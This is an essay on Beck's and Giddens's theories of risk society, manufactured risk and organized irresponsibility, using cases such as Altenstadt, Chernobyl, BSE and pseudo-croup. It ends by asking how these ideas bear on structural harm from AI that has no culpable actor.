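# Manufactured risk and organized irresponsibility: Beck, Giddens and harm without a culpable actor in AI

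## What Beck and Giddens meant by a risk society

"Risk society" is the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's name for a society whose main conflicts increasingly concern dangers that its own science and industry produce. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens took up the term in the 1990s and gave it much of its English vocabulary, including the phrase "manufactured risk". They wrote about nuclear power, pesticides, food scares and financial markets, and were interested in the harm that builds up in these cases while firms, laboratories and ministries do more or less what people expect of them.

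Beck set out the idea in *Risk Society* (1992). The German original appeared on 25 September 1986, five months after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Beck wrote the book before the accident, though many readers took it for a response. Veit Braun and Vicky Kluzik (2026), in *Beck to the Future*, a fortieth-anniversary essay for the German social-science site Soziopolis, report that he finished the preface in April 1986 and knew nothing of Chernobyl while drafting the manuscript. In May he hurriedly added a preamble in which he treated the disaster as confirmation of his argument.

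The German edition sold about 60,000 copies in five years. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, the sociologists who introduced the English translation, thought this almost unheard of for a social science book that was not a textbook. In 1990 the German Sociological Association named its conference after Beck's thesis. Braun and Kluzik count 25 editions and translations into 35 languages, but they also describe a steep decline, with most sociology degrees no longer teaching the book. They still find its account of hazardous substances, weakening scientific authority and overburdened parliaments oddly current, and they ask why it has so few readers in its own discipline.

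Giddens arrived at similar views separately. *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) grew out of lectures he gave at Stanford in April 1988. Lash and Wynne called the parallel remarkable because Beck had started from the study of institutions and Giddens from abstract social theory. Beck and Giddens later wrote *Reflexive Modernization* (1994) with Lash. Giddens set out his views on risk most compactly in a lecture to lawyers at the London School of Economics in May 1998, which he published as *Risk and Responsibility* (1999).

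### Hazard, risk and manufactured risk

Giddens distinguishes between "risk" and "danger", which are near synonyms in ordinary English. A hazard is a danger as such, whether or not anyone has thought about it. A risk is a danger that people regard as open to decision, something they might foresee, weigh and avoid, so the idea of risk implies a wish for some control over the future. Medieval life was full of hazards, Giddens says, but people saw them as sent by God or simply as part of the world, and had no notion of risk. On his account, Western explorers first used the word for voyages into uncharted waters, and its use later shifted from space to time.

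Beck ties the word "risk" more closely to industry. He defines it as "a systematic way of dealing with hazards and insecurities" that modernization itself brings about. He concedes that Columbus took risks too, but says they were personal and had a note of bravery. Beck does not use the word consistently, however. Shortly after defining it, he writes that by risks he means above all radioactivity, along with toxins and pollutants in air, water and food, which are hazards rather than a way of dealing with them. Critics have complained ever since that he wavers between treating risk as a physical fact and treating it as a social construction.

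Giddens then draws a more useful distinction, between external and manufactured risk. **External risk** comes from events that strike individuals unexpectedly, from outside, but happen regularly enough across a population to be predicted and insured against. An actuary can't say which workers will fall ill next year, but can estimate roughly how many will. Private insurers rely on that regularity. In Giddens's reading, the welfare state did too, because it treated sickness, disablement and unemployment as accidents of fate for which everyone should pool the cost. **Manufactured risk** is created by human development itself, above all through science and technology, in situations people have very little previous experience of. With so few past cases, actuaries lack the data to estimate it. People often don't know what the risks are, let alone how probable they are.

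Giddens took his examples from the news of the 1990s. One was BSE, or mad cow disease, a brain disease of cattle that had thrown British farming into crisis. He told his audience that nobody could say whether to eat beef, because the danger appeared slight but a related human disease might still break out five, ten or twenty years later. He also cited Chernobyl, saying that more than ten years after the explosion, no one knew whether the fallout had affected hundreds of people or millions, and that long-term effects would be diffuse and therefore hard to trace. Braun and Kluzik, writing 28 years after Giddens, put the direct deaths from radiation poisoning at around 50 and the later deaths at several thousand.

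Lloyd's, the London insurance market, is the most instructive case because insurers price risk for a living. Lloyd's suffered ruinous losses in the years before the lecture. The popular explanation was that complacent upper-class investors and their brokers were to blame. Giddens pointed instead to new findings about the toxicity of asbestos, which turned old policies into enormous liabilities, and to a run of natural disasters that, he suggested, climate change might have made worse. If he was right about the disasters, a risk that insurers had always treated as external was becoming a manufactured one, and their records of past losses were becoming a less reliable guide to future ones. However, he offered no evidence against the popular explanation, and the two are compatible, since careless underwriters can also face new kinds of risk.

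Giddens traced the shift from external to manufactured risk to two longer-term changes. The first, which he called the end of nature, was that human intervention now reaches almost every part of the physical world, so people worry less about what nature may do to them and more about what they have done to nature. The second, the end of tradition, was that custom no longer settles what work a woman does, whom people marry or what they eat for breakfast. People now choose these things amid conflicting expert advice.

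### How side effects change a society

Beck and Giddens both place risk inside a larger account of modernization. In simple modernization, industry, science and the nation state displace a traditional order. Reflexive modernization begins when modern society has to deal with the consequences of its own success. Giddens describes it as coming to terms with the limits and contradictions of the modern order. Beck and Lau (2005), in *Theorie und Empirie reflexiver Modernisierung*, use the term for the stage at which modernization increasingly involves dealing with problems it has created. Beck argued that modernization had dissolved feudal society in the nineteenth century and produced industrial society, which it was now dissolving in turn.

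In Beck's account, this begins when growing production and the welfare state reduce hunger enough that it no longer overshadows every other problem in rich countries. For many people there, he notes, being overweight has replaced hunger as a problem. The same growth in production releases pollutants. While poverty was still pressing, people accepted some damage in exchange for escaping it, and those who caused the damage could excuse it as a "latent side effect".

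Meanwhile, the side effects accumulate. Beck complains that safety assessments look at one pollutant or product at a time, though the same person breathes, drinks and eats all of them, and amounts that look insignificant separately may be significant together. People cannot sense most of these substances, so they learn about them only through instruments, theories and experts. By the time scientists investigate the damage, newspapers report it and campaigners object, the struggle against scarcity that once justified it has lost its urgency, so the justification is less convincing.

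Public recognition then changes institutions. Beck's recurring example is forest death, which spread to Norway and Sweden even though they had hardly any heavily polluting industry. Once the public accepts that industrial emissions are killing trees, the remedy lies inside the factory, so product planning and technical equipment, which managers had treated as their own affair, become political questions. Markets collapse, capital loses value, and officials start checking decisions that firms used to make alone. An appreciation of Beck on openDemocracy gives German nuclear power as another typical case, in which a product of the industrial era provoked a protest movement and helped create a new party, the Greens.

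Nobody in this sequence sets out to transform society. The engineers want electricity, the farmers want higher yields, and most protesters want a particular poison out of their water. Beck wrote that industrial society leaves the stage "on the tip-toes of normality, via the back stairs of side effects". He meant that this kind of change needs neither the revolution that older social theory expected nor a crisis. A side effect in his sense is an unintended consequence of an activity that is working as planned. In a 2006 lecture, *Living in the world risk society*, he still classed ecological and financial dangers as side effects, but he classed terrorism as intentional catastrophe.

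Chernobyl, the event that made Beck's book famous, fits this definition awkwardly because an exploding reactor is a malfunction. The theory much better describes a power station that runs exactly to specification while its smoke damages a forest two countries away. Beck answered that nuclear accidents no longer fit the ordinary meaning of "accident", since their effects outlast generations and harm people who were not yet born when they happened.

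The last step in the sequence is also less certain than the others. Lash and Wynne describe British farm workers who reported that herbicides were making them ill. The government referred the complaint to its Pesticides Advisory Committee, whose members, mostly toxicologists, consulted the laboratory literature and found no risk. The workers returned with a larger dossier of medical cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdote. Under further pressure, the committee added that the product was safe if manufacturers made it and workers used it under the correct conditions. The workers knew that on real farms the instructions were often illegible and the protective clothing inadequate. The institution changed almost nothing even though the people affected had made the side effect known.

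### Where Beck and Giddens part

Beck used "reflexive" to mean that modern society confronts the results of its own actions, whether or not anybody has understood them, which is closer to a reflex. In a passage from the 1994 book, quoted in a review on the Chinese law site 公法评论, he calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to read the word as society thinking about itself, and says that it implies self-confrontation first and reflection only afterwards. Rasborg (2021), in *Reflexive Modernity*, accordingly separates Beck's structural reflexivity from individuals' self-reflection, and suspects that even Zygmunt Bauman, another prominent theorist of modernity, confused the two.

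Giddens gives knowledge a larger role than Beck does. Lash and Wynne trace his view to his earlier idea of the "double hermeneutic", roughly that people change their behaviour in response to what social scientists say about them, so the knowledge becomes part of what it describes. Applied to institutions, this means that they constantly revise their practices in light of new information. This revision is a basic feature of modern life and begins long before any side effect causes a scandal. Giddens thinks it does not make society easier to control, because science creates as many uncertainties as it removes.

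Beck and Giddens differ here in emphasis. Beck also held that knowledge gains political weight in a risk society, because an invisible danger matters politically only once somebody has identified it. But in his sequence understanding comes after the damage has begun, whereas for Giddens it has been shaping events all along. Giddens suggested that an established public dialogue about technological change might have prevented the BSE debacle. On a strict reading of Beck's sequence, that dialogue would start only after the cattle had fallen ill.

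### Is a risk society a more dangerous one?

Giddens described a risk society as more preoccupied with the future and with safety than earlier societies, but not intrinsically more hazardous. Many people nonetheless take the term to mean that life has become more dangerous. He added that a risk society also brings a wider range of choices, though these are unequally distributed by class and income. Mythen (2004), in the critical introduction *Ulrich Beck*, notes that Beck too based his argument on the nature of risks rather than their quantity. The modern risks Beck described cross borders, and people cannot detect them with their senses or calculate them by the usual methods. A country could face such risks even if its people were living longer than ever.

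Beck is partly to blame for the confusion. He called risk society a "catastrophic society" and wrote that modernization had unleashed hazards on a scale previously unknown, which seems to be a claim about the amount of risk as well as its kind. Mythen reports a dispute over whether risks to public health have grown. The sociologist Frank Furedi, for example, argues that the public is far more afraid than the actual probabilities justify. Better detection also complicates any count, because research that looks for dangers will find more of them.

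A more serious weakness is the lack of strong evidence that a new kind of society has arrived. Mythen objects that Beck relied on hand-picked examples and a few worst-case accidents, and finds little evidence that worry about risk has displaced worry about poverty and inequality. Beck said from the start that he was not offering systematic proof. In the preface he describes the book as projective theory "without any methodological safeguards", and in the first chapter he says that West Germany was not yet a risk society but had been becoming one since the early 1970s at the latest. From 1999 he and his colleagues ran a research centre in the Munich area to test the theory, and Beck and Lau accepted that the evidence might go against them. They also granted that any line between a first and a second modernity is partly arbitrary, and defended theirs by pointing to the research it made possible.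 The sequence from success to side effect to institutional change does not depend on that line. It can hold for one technology and fail for another, so it has to be checked case by case.

### The question for artificial intelligence

AI researchers have since described structural risk, which looks much like Beck's side effects. It comes from how AI changes incentives and environments, or is shaped by them, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. An inquiry into such harm might find that developers built what they meant to build, customers used it as intended and regulators followed their rules. Beck thought modern institutions were badly equipped for cases like this. In *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*, he gave a chapter to what he called organized irresponsibility, meaning arrangements under which people and organizations create a danger but none of them has to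 answer for it. His theory raises the question of whether AI harm of this kind really has no culpable actor, or whether that actor only becomes hard to find because of how firms, courts and governments look for one.

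## Beck's case that institutions make harm unattributable

Beck introduced the term "organized irresponsibility" in *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk* (published in German in 1988 and in English in 1995). He had already described most of the mechanisms behind the term in *Risk Society*, where he used them to explain how a pollutant could make large numbers of people ill without any court or ministry finding that anyone had caused the illness.

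*Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era* (Galantino, 2022) distinguishes attributability, the possibility of tracing an action back to the agent who caused it, from accountability, which means having to answer for the action's concrete results. A factory can be the undisputed source of a discharge and still not be accountable for it, because its permit covers the discharge and it owes nobody anything. Beck rarely makes this distinction, though some of the mechanisms he describes hide who caused a harm, while others let a known agent avoid answering for it.

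### Everyone is a cause

Beck asks who is contaminating farmland. The farmers spread the chemicals, but he says that the rules of the European Economic Community force them to overproduce with heavy fertilizer use to survive. The chemical industry sells them products that the authorities have licensed with the support of scientists, and neither the officials nor the scientists farm the land. Each group can describe its part as small, legal and more or less forced on it by the others. Beck concludes that everyone is "cause and effect, and thus non-cause".

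The path from any one of these contributors to a victim is long. In Beck's example, a woman nursing her baby in a Munich suburb is connected to the makers of agricultural chemicals and to farmers she has never met. Researchers had even found the insecticide DDT in Antarctic penguins. People can't observe such a connection directly, so they have to infer it, and those who stand to lose by the inference can challenge it.

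Beck illustrates this with the dying forests. People first suspected bark beetles, squirrels or the local forestry office, so the problem looked like one of pests or sloppy management. Once suspicion moved to industry, the possible causes multiplied to include sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, cars, coal-fired power stations and smoke from a neighbouring country. Every accused industry had a reason to blame another, and companies increasingly employed their own scientists to do so.

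The division of labour also changes how people see their own conduct. People who work in a large system can keep doing harm without feeling personally responsible, because the system seems to act through them. Beck describes this as acting physically without acting morally or politically. A farmer who would never tip poison into a neighbour's well may spread nitrogen fertilizer for thirty years while nitrate sinks towards the groundwater, and see this as what farming now requires.

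Beck later applied the same reasoning to the world market. Galantino reports that Beck, writing after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, called it a new form of organized irresponsibility, so impersonal that it had no responsibilities even to itself. No participant is strong enough to change the overall flow of money, so none seems to blame for where it goes. The sociologist Dean Curran has since developed this argument about finance.

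The farming example proves less than Beck wants, however. He remarks in passing that the authorities could have banned or drastically limited the toxic chemicals long ago. If so, at least one participant had the power to stop the damage and did not use it. Sharing responsibility among many people does not reduce each person's share to zero. Beck's point holds better as a claim about what institutions examine. A licensing office checks whether a product meets the licensing requirements, and an agricultural ministry checks whether farms produce enough. Both may find everything in order because neither is responsible for assessing the combined effect of all the permitted steps.

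### One polluter, one cause

People who sue because they believe pollution has harmed them usually have to show that a particular defendant caused their particular injury. German lawyers and officials applied the polluter pays principle, under which whoever caused the damage bears its cost. Beck did not oppose making polluters pay, but he objected that the principle presupposes an identifiable polluter, while in practice the air holds pollutants from many smokestacks and the illnesses they contribute to have other possible causes.

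Suppose a town would have 100 cases of a lung disease each year without any industry, and one factory's emissions add 50 more. The factory has made 50 people ill, but doctors cannot tell which of the 150 patients they are, so each patient has only a one-in-three chance of being among them. If the court requires every patient to show that the factory more probably than not caused their illness, all 150 will lose.

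If nine more factories open, each as dirty as the first, and the harm grows in proportion, there will be 500 extra cases and 600 patients in all. Any patient can then show that industrial pollution probably caused their illness, since it caused five in every six cases. But the chance that the first factory caused a given patient's illness has dropped from one in three to one in twelve. Each factory therefore has a better defence than the first had alone, even though the town has ten times as much industrial disease.

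Beck's best-known illustration is a glassworks at Altenstadt in Bavaria, which he discussed in *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk* and in the article *From Industrial Society to the Risk Society* (1992). The damage in the town was obvious and people knew which factory the dust came from, but the trial ended without a conviction. Other glassworks in the area released the same pollutants, which made it harder to link the damage to this one. Beck concluded sardonically that the more people pollute, the less pollution anyone has committed.

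Altenstadt is a single case, and Beck picked it because it suited his argument, but it shows what "unattributable" can mean. The residents could look up at the chimney and see where the damage came from. The damage still could not be attributed by the standard a court applies before it punishes somebody. That standard is there for a good reason, because it also protects innocent defendants.

Scientists are similarly strict about proving cause. A researcher who announces a connection that turns out to be false damages his reputation. If he wrongly reports that no connection has been established, he risks much less, while a patient may suffer irreversible liver damage. Researchers therefore have a professional reason to demand strong proof, and the stronger the proof they demand, the fewer risks they recognize. Beck writes of a "covert coalition" between strict scientific practice and the threats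 to life that it allows. He does not claim that researchers intend this. Their rule suits the search for knowledge, but when officials use it to decide whether to protect people, they in practice let activities continue until someone proves harm.

Beck reports that judges in Japan, by contrast, had stopped holding the impossibility of rigorous proof against the victims. They accepted causation where statistics linked pollution levels to certain diseases, and in a series of trials they ordered several firms to make enormous payments. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies partly in legal rules as well as in the chemistry. Beck says little about the drawbacks of the looser rule. In the invented town with one factory, a court that accepted the correlation and compensated every patient would make the owner pay for 150 illnesses when the emissions had caused 50.

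### Permitted limits and the two apples

Even where the source of a pollutant is certain, the firm responsible may not be accountable for the harm, because it kept within a legal limit. Governments set maximum levels for toxic substances in air, water and food. Beck grants that these limits may prevent the very worst, but he calls them "blank checks" to poison people and nature a bit. A manufacturer that stays below the limit has, by official definition, poisoned nobody, even if its product harms the people who swallow it. The industry that emits the substance then causes the harm jointly with the officials and politicians who decided how much of it was acceptable.

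The limits also cover one substance at a time, the weakness Beck saw in safety assessments generally. He compares the situation to a gang of poisoners who stand before their victim and assure the judge that each of them kept well below the acceptable level. If ten people each administer a fifth of a lethal dose, the victim receives twice the lethal dose, but each poisoner can truthfully say that his own portion would not have killed anyone.

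Beck argues that averages also hide who is harmed. In 1985 West Germany's Council of Experts on Environmental Issues reported that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous on average. In its next sentence, the council added that dangerous concentrations did sometimes occur in children living close to industrial sources. Beck answers with the example of two men who have two apples. One man eats both, so on average they have eaten one each, but the other man is still hungry. Beck admits that the average might be the real exposure for people other than these children, but he objects that nobody had checked whether particular jobs, diets or neighbourhoods came with much higher exposure.

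Parents of children with pseudo-croup, which causes attacks of coughing and choking, found the same problem in the measurements of sulphur dioxide. By 1985 they had formed more than 100 citizens' groups across Germany. Investigations had found surprisingly many cases even at short-term levels of 200 micrograms per cubic metre, and German rules permitted 400. According to Beck, the parents showed that official results stayed within the limit only because peak values from heavily polluted districts had been averaged with values from leafy suburbs. They objected that the average value was not what was making their children sick. For example, if a district measures 600 micrograms and a suburb measures 100, the average is 350, which is within the limit even though nobody in either place is breathing air at that level.

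Beck is scathing about how regulators set limits for toxic substances. His example is TCDD, the dioxin released in the industrial accident at Seveso in Italy. Guinea pigs are 10 to 20 times more sensitive to it than mice and 3,000 to 5,000 times more sensitive than hamsters. These figures don't show how much a person can tolerate, let alone an infant or a pregnant woman, so regulators apply a safety factor, a margin for what they do not know. Beck compares this to filling in a lottery ticket. The comparison goes too far, because a large margin can be a reasonable response to ignorance, and wide differences between species are a reason to make it larger.

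Beck's argument is stronger on what happens after a substance goes on sale. Laboratory staff carefully record how animals react to it, but nobody systematically records how the millions of people who then take it in small doses react. Beck calls this a permanent experiment in which the subjects have to notice their own symptoms, collect the data and prove that a particular toxin is to blame. When they try, experts can tell them that their exposure was below the limit, even though only people's reactions could have shown whether the limit was right.

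Manufacturers face even less trouble over substances that the rules leave out. The German decree on maximum amounts in food covered only pesticides, so it omitted entire families of toxins that did not legally count as pesticides. Officials generally needed three or four years to appraise a new compound once they noticed it, and firms could use it without restriction in the meantime. The American Council on Environmental Quality had warned that more than four million chemical compounds existed and that very little was known about their possible effects on health. A substance could therefore escape official suspicion simply because nobody had examined it.

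### Where insurance gives out

Modern societies can help victims without finding a culprit. An insurer can pay for a burned house or a crushed hand without settling whose fault it was. The French theorist François Ewald, on whom Beck drew, described how accident statistics and financial compensation allowed states to promise their citizens some security against an uncertain future. Beck argued that this arrangement no longer works for the largest hazards, which makes it matter more that courts cannot identify a guilty party.

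Beck's argument concerns four assumptions behind ordinary insurance. One is that losses can be compensated. Money can replace a roof or a year's wages, but it can't restore a region that people can no longer live in. Another is that aftercare will be possible. Accident plans depend on doctors, fire crews and undamaged hospitals being available afterwards, but the worst accidents could overwhelm them or put them out of action.

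Insurance also needs an accident with a definite place, date and list of people affected. The harm from Chernobyl exceeded those limits, so no insurer could finish settling the claims. Galantino reports that the accident contaminated more than 200,000 square kilometres and affected over five million people. More than thirty years later, the site needed a steel arch before workers could begin dismantling it, and the clean-up will go on for another hundred years.

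The last requirement is calculable odds. In its simplest form, an insurance premium is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, plus the insurer's costs and profit. Beck objects that studies of reactor safety include only the accidents that engineers can quantify, and leave the rest as a "residual risk" that everyone else has to bear. He adds that no accident can strictly refute an estimate of probability. If experts say that a reactor will explode once in a million years and it explodes next week, the estimate may still have been right. When the possible loss is annihilation, opponents of nuclear power may reasonably think that even a tiny probability is too high, and multiplying that probability by the size of the loss does not settle the disagreement.

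Beck took the behaviour of insurers as practical confirmation of his case, and wrote that atomic plants were neither privately insured nor insurable, a claim that critics have disputed. His reasoning about responsibility depends less on that claim than on who pays for the largest losses. If insurance covers much less than the worst case, the operator keeps the income from the plant while the public bears the remaining danger. Hidden causes matter little here, unlike in the pollution cases, because everyone knows whose reactor exploded. The operator could not pay for the damage even if a court ordered it to and it wanted to obey.

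### The rules that decide what counts as a risk

Behind the proof, the limits and the insurance policies there are rules that somebody made. Beck, in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, calls them relations of definition, by analogy with Marx's relations of production. For Marx, power in industrial society came from owning factories and machines. Beck thinks that power in a risk society also comes from control over what counts as a danger and what counts as evidence of one. He breaks this down into four questions:

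- Who decides how dangerous a product or technology is: the firms that make it, the people who benefit or suffer from it, or a public agency?
- What knowledge about causes and effects do the deciders accept, what remains unknown, and who has to submit proof to whom?
- How much proof is enough when experts disagree and can offer only probabilities?
- Once harm has occurred, who decides on compensation and on future controls?

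The sulphur dioxide dispute shows how much depends on the answers to these questions. Officials decided what level was dangerous, accepted measuring stations as a source of knowledge, and gave little weight to what parents saw at night in their children's bedrooms. The parents had to prove the connection by the standards of people who doubted it. These answers made the parents likely to lose before anyone looked at a particular child. In Japan, the firms paid after judges changed the answer to the third question.

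Rules of this kind need not always favour industry. In a passage of *Ecological Politics* that Galantino quotes, Beck says that under the prevailing rules of proof one can prove both culpability and innocence, until it becomes hard to tell plaintiffs from defendants. This confusion still helps firms more than the people who may have been harmed, because a firm can keep selling its product while the experts argue, but a person who is already ill gets nothing until they finish. Beck therefore wanted producers to carry the burden of proof.

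The idea of relations of definition also implies that harm becomes unattributable partly through institutional choices, and not simply because modern life is complicated, as *Risk Society* sometimes suggests. Suppose ten factories emit sulphur dioxide and a victim cannot show which one caused the harm. A court could dismiss the claim or make all ten pay in proportion to their emissions. The physical facts are the same in either case, and people with authority choose how the law responds to them.

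### What "organized" adds

Beck locates the failure in how science as an institution approaches risk, not in individual scientists or disciplines. Replacing people who are irresponsible in the ordinary sense, such as a bribed inspector or a scientist who hides bad results, would therefore not cure it. A more conscientious toxicologist would be even slower to announce a connection, a fairer judge would insist more firmly on proof against the accused, and the agency would apply its limits more exactly. With everyone doing a better job, the person with the damaged lungs might find it even harder to hold anyone responsible.

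Beck doesn't keep to this consistently. In the same chapter he accuses scientists of "cheating tactics" and says that continued faith in acceptable levels is enough to call for the public prosecutor, which implies that there is somebody to charge. The two positions are compatible if blame can change over time. Beck allows that people could have made the mistake innocently while nearly everyone believed in progress, but not after widespread protests and published statistics on illness and death. On that reading, organized irresponsibility can begin without culprits and acquire them later, as the people in charge of the rules learn what those rules are doing and keep them anyway.

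The phrase "organized irresponsibility" is older than Beck's book. Galantino finds an early formulation in the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who wrote in 1951 that organized irresponsibility was "a leading characteristic of modern industrial societies everywhere". Mills was writing about power, and argued that people in pre-capitalist societies knew who ruled them and had a definite target if they rebelled. In a modern organization control is anonymous, so anxiety tends to replace fear and it becomes hard to say who really has power. Beck shifted the problem from power to hazards. Someone with a complete chart of who gives orders in the chemical industry would know who has power there, but might still be unable to connect anyone on the chart to a child's illness.

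Galantino applies the idea to recent politics. One way responsibility can disappear is when politicians present a choice as purely technical. In February 2020 the Italian health minister, asked whether members of parliament should wear masks, said that scientists, not politicians, decided the measures against the coronavirus. But scientists can't determine how much freedom or income a country should give up to reduce infections. A government that claims only to follow the science makes that choice without appearing to. When it goes wrong, the politicians can blame their advisers, who can reply that they only gave advice.

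Irresponsibility in Galantino's sense is compatible with a trial and a conviction, as the case of the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, in central Italy, shows. A court convicted seven members of the national Major Risks Commission of manslaughter for their poor assessment of the danger. In 2015 the Supreme Court acquitted six of them, while the seventh, a former deputy head of a civil protection department, received a two-year sentence. Galantino finds it remarkable that local administrators never had to answer, in court or in public debate, for failing to examine and strengthen the buildings or prepare the population. She makes a similar point about a serious workplace accident at ThyssenKrupp in Turin in 2007. The trial established serious individual faults, but she argues that concentrating on a dangerous person leaves out everyone else's share of the responsibility and protects the belief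 that organizations can fully control their technology. A wider inquiry would still have had to include the individual faults.

In the opposite case, a leader loudly claims a decision as his own and dismisses the experts. The decision is attributable again because everybody knows who made it, but accountability does not return, since a leader who treats evidence as just another opinion can also deny that the results were bad. Galantino adds that such leaders tend to take credit when a policy succeeds and blame another party or another level of government when it fails.

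## Giddens's case that manufactured risk unsettles responsibility

Giddens took the phrase "organized irresponsibility" from Beck, but in his 1998 lecture to lawyers he treated it as only one of six consequences of manufactured risk. He thought that guilty parties could escape blame, but also that people could end up paying for harm they had barely caused, and that those who wanted to act responsibly could struggle to know what that required.

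### Authorship, conduct and liability

Giddens separates three meanings of "responsibility", a word he says entered English only in the late eighteenth century. Someone who causes an event is responsible for it as its author. We also call people responsible when they behave ethically and are ready to account for what they do. Finally, responsibility can mean an obligation or liability, such as a duty to pay for damage.

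In an ordinary accident, all of these usually fall on the same person. A driver who jumps a red light and hits another car caused the collision, behaved badly and owes the other driver money. Giddens mentions, for another purpose, a case in which they do not all fall on the same person. Until about thirty years before his lecture, he says, doctors encouraged smoking as a way to relax. A doctor who gave that advice in good faith may have helped to cause a patient's cancer, but behaved conscientiously by the standards of the time and probably owed the patient nothing.

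Responsibility, like risk, presupposes a decision, so nobody is responsible for an act of God such as hail. It also requires that the decision have discernible consequences, and manufactured risk makes this condition hard to meet. Somebody still decides to approve a product or build a plant, but nobody can tell at the time what the consequences will be, and years later experts may still disagree about whether there were any.

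In an interview with the website Edge, Giddens contrasted BSE with driving, for which insurers have a long record of past accidents. That record also helps a court decide whether a driver took an unreasonable risk, because it shows roughly how dangerous the manoeuvre was. A court has much less evidence of the danger when it judges a minister who had to decide, early in the BSE epidemic, whether to let people eat beef.

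Giddens concludes that responsibility can "neither easily be attributed nor assumed". The difficulty of assuming responsibility is an addition to Beck, who wrote mostly about victims trying to make a reluctant firm answer for its pollution. Even a firm that wants to take responsibility for a new product may not know which dangers to guard against or how much money to set aside.

His financial example is less convincing. Nick Leeson was a trader whose losses brought down Barings Bank, and many people blamed the bank's old-fashioned, upper-class management. The writer Simon Sebag Montefiore instead compared traders like Leeson to astronauts who had stepped outside without a lifeline, into systems they did not understand. Giddens agreed and extended the comparison to everyone, because he thought we all now live on a technological frontier that no one completely understands. But however poorly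 Leeson understood the futures markets, he knew he was deceiving people when he hid his losses, and he went to prison for it.

### When no one answers, and when anyone might

Giddens understands organized irresponsibility much as Beck does, as a situation in which people produce harms without being held accountable for them. Beck traces it to rules about proof and permitted limits. Giddens also attributes it to people's habit of treating manufactured risks as if they were external ones. They expect an actuary to work out the danger from past trends, or an expert to settle the matter. When neither can, the harm looks like nobody's fault, even though the decisions that produced it are on record.

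Manufactured risk also changes how individuals and the community share responsibility. If illness strikes at random, it makes sense for everyone to share the cost. Giddens accepts that many people fall ill through no fault of their own, but points out that a large proportion of illness depends on how people live and on surroundings that other people have created. He concludes that individuals, not only the government or an insurer, have to take on some of the liability, for example by smoking less. He uses the same reasoning to explain why politicians had begun to say that welfare rights should come with responsibilities.

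This part of the argument could easily excuse the wrong people. Giddens mentions smokers and the doctors who once encouraged them, but he leaves out the companies that sold the cigarettes. He does distinguish individuals who cannot be held culpable from organizations that escape blame under organized irresponsibility. But he doesn't say how to divide liability when a person's habits and a company's product both contribute to an illness, which a court or insurer would need to know.

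Responsibility also extends further in time. Giddens says people owed relatively little to future generations when nature was largely intact. Now that industry is transforming the environment, today's decisions affect what those generations will inherit. But unlike the parents in Beck's pollution cases, future generations can't form a citizens' group or bring a lawsuit.

Giddens's less noticed prediction is that organized irresponsibility can produce too much blame as well as too little. Where a society has no effective way to deal with it, and people no longer share an understanding of who answers for what, he says "culpability can appear everywhere". He connects this with the litigious society, in which having to pay compensation no longer depends on having caused the harm. For example, he might have to pay if somebody slipped on his garden path.

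The prediction is plausible, and it helps explain how people can complain about a compensation culture while large polluters go unpunished. Someone who slips on a path knows where it happened and who owns the path, but someone with damaged lungs may have breathed smoke from ten factories. If people sue whomever they can find, blame will tend to fall on whoever is easiest to connect with an injury, whatever their share in causing it.

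However, Giddens offers no figures on lawsuits, and says only that manufactured uncertainty is "probably" connected with them. His example of someone slipping on a garden path is also odd, since that risk is not new. Separating payment from proof of causation is also not always bad. If a court made ten factories share the cost of an illness without proof of which one caused it, the patient would receive compensation when they might otherwise receive nothing.

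### Trust in expert systems

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens explains why people live with risks they can't check themselves. They rely on what he calls expert systems, the technical and professional knowledge that organizes large parts of our surroundings. He walks upstairs in his house without fear, though he knows little about how the architect and builder made it safe. When he drives to the airport, he depends on the people who designed the car, the road and the traffic lights, and on many more when he boards the plane.

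Giddens defines trust as confidence in the reliability of a person or system, where that confidence rests on faith. This can be faith in a friend's honesty or love or, with an expert system, in the correctness of principles we do not understand. He adds that faith in expert systems has some practical support, because houses seldom collapse and regulators license machines and inspect aircraft manufacturers. But we need trust only because we lack full information, so he calls all trust blind in a certain sense.

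Giddens disagrees with the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann about trust, and their disagreement affects who can be blamed for harm. For Luhmann, people trust when they know they have alternatives and choose one anyway. A woman who buys a used car from a dealer, knowing it might be a dud, will partly blame herself if it breaks down, whereas someone who never considered an alternative will blame others. Giddens objects that trust is usually a continuous state that people don't stop to think about, and that refusing to act can also be risky. Nobody can opt out of the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, it is harder to argue that people accepted a danger simply by continuing to use the technology.

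Giddens argues that this trust can be damaged when people discover that experts took risks on their behalf and concealed them, or that experts had not realized how dangerous something was. He considers the second discovery more damaging because it throws doubt on the idea of expertise itself. It is also worse for accountability, because there is nobody to accuse of a cover-up.

The artificial sweetener cyclamate shows how little a layperson can do with expert advice that keeps changing. As Giddens tells it, the US Food and Drug Administration classed cyclamate as generally safe until researchers found that rats given large doses were prone to certain cancers, and a ban followed in 1970. As low-calorie drinks became popular, manufacturers pressed the agency to reconsider, and in 1984 one of its committees decided that cyclamate did not cause cancer. A year later the National Academy of Sciences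 declared it unsafe in combination with saccharin, another sweetener, but probably harmless on its own. Scientists are supposed to revise their conclusions, so the reversals alone don't show that anyone behaved badly. But a shopper could not tell how much of the change in 1984 came from better evidence and how much from the manufacturers' lobbying.

### The juggernaut

Giddens's best-known image is of modernity as a juggernaut, "a runaway engine of enormous power". He says that people can collectively drive it to some extent, but that it threatens to rush out of control and could tear itself apart. It crushes people who resist it, and it sometimes veers off its steady path in directions nobody foresaw. The word comes from a Hindi title of the god Krishna. Worshippers took his idol through the streets each year on a huge cart, and some were said to have thrown themselves under its wheels.

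Giddens meant the image to replace two older ones. The German sociologist Max Weber had described modern life as a steel-hard cage of bureaucratic routine, but Giddens thought that large organizations also leave room for spontaneity. Marx had portrayed modernity as a monster that people could tame, on the grounds that they can always control what they have created. Giddens rejected that claim. He also warned against taking his own image too literally, because modernity contains conflicting influences and isn't a single integrated machine.

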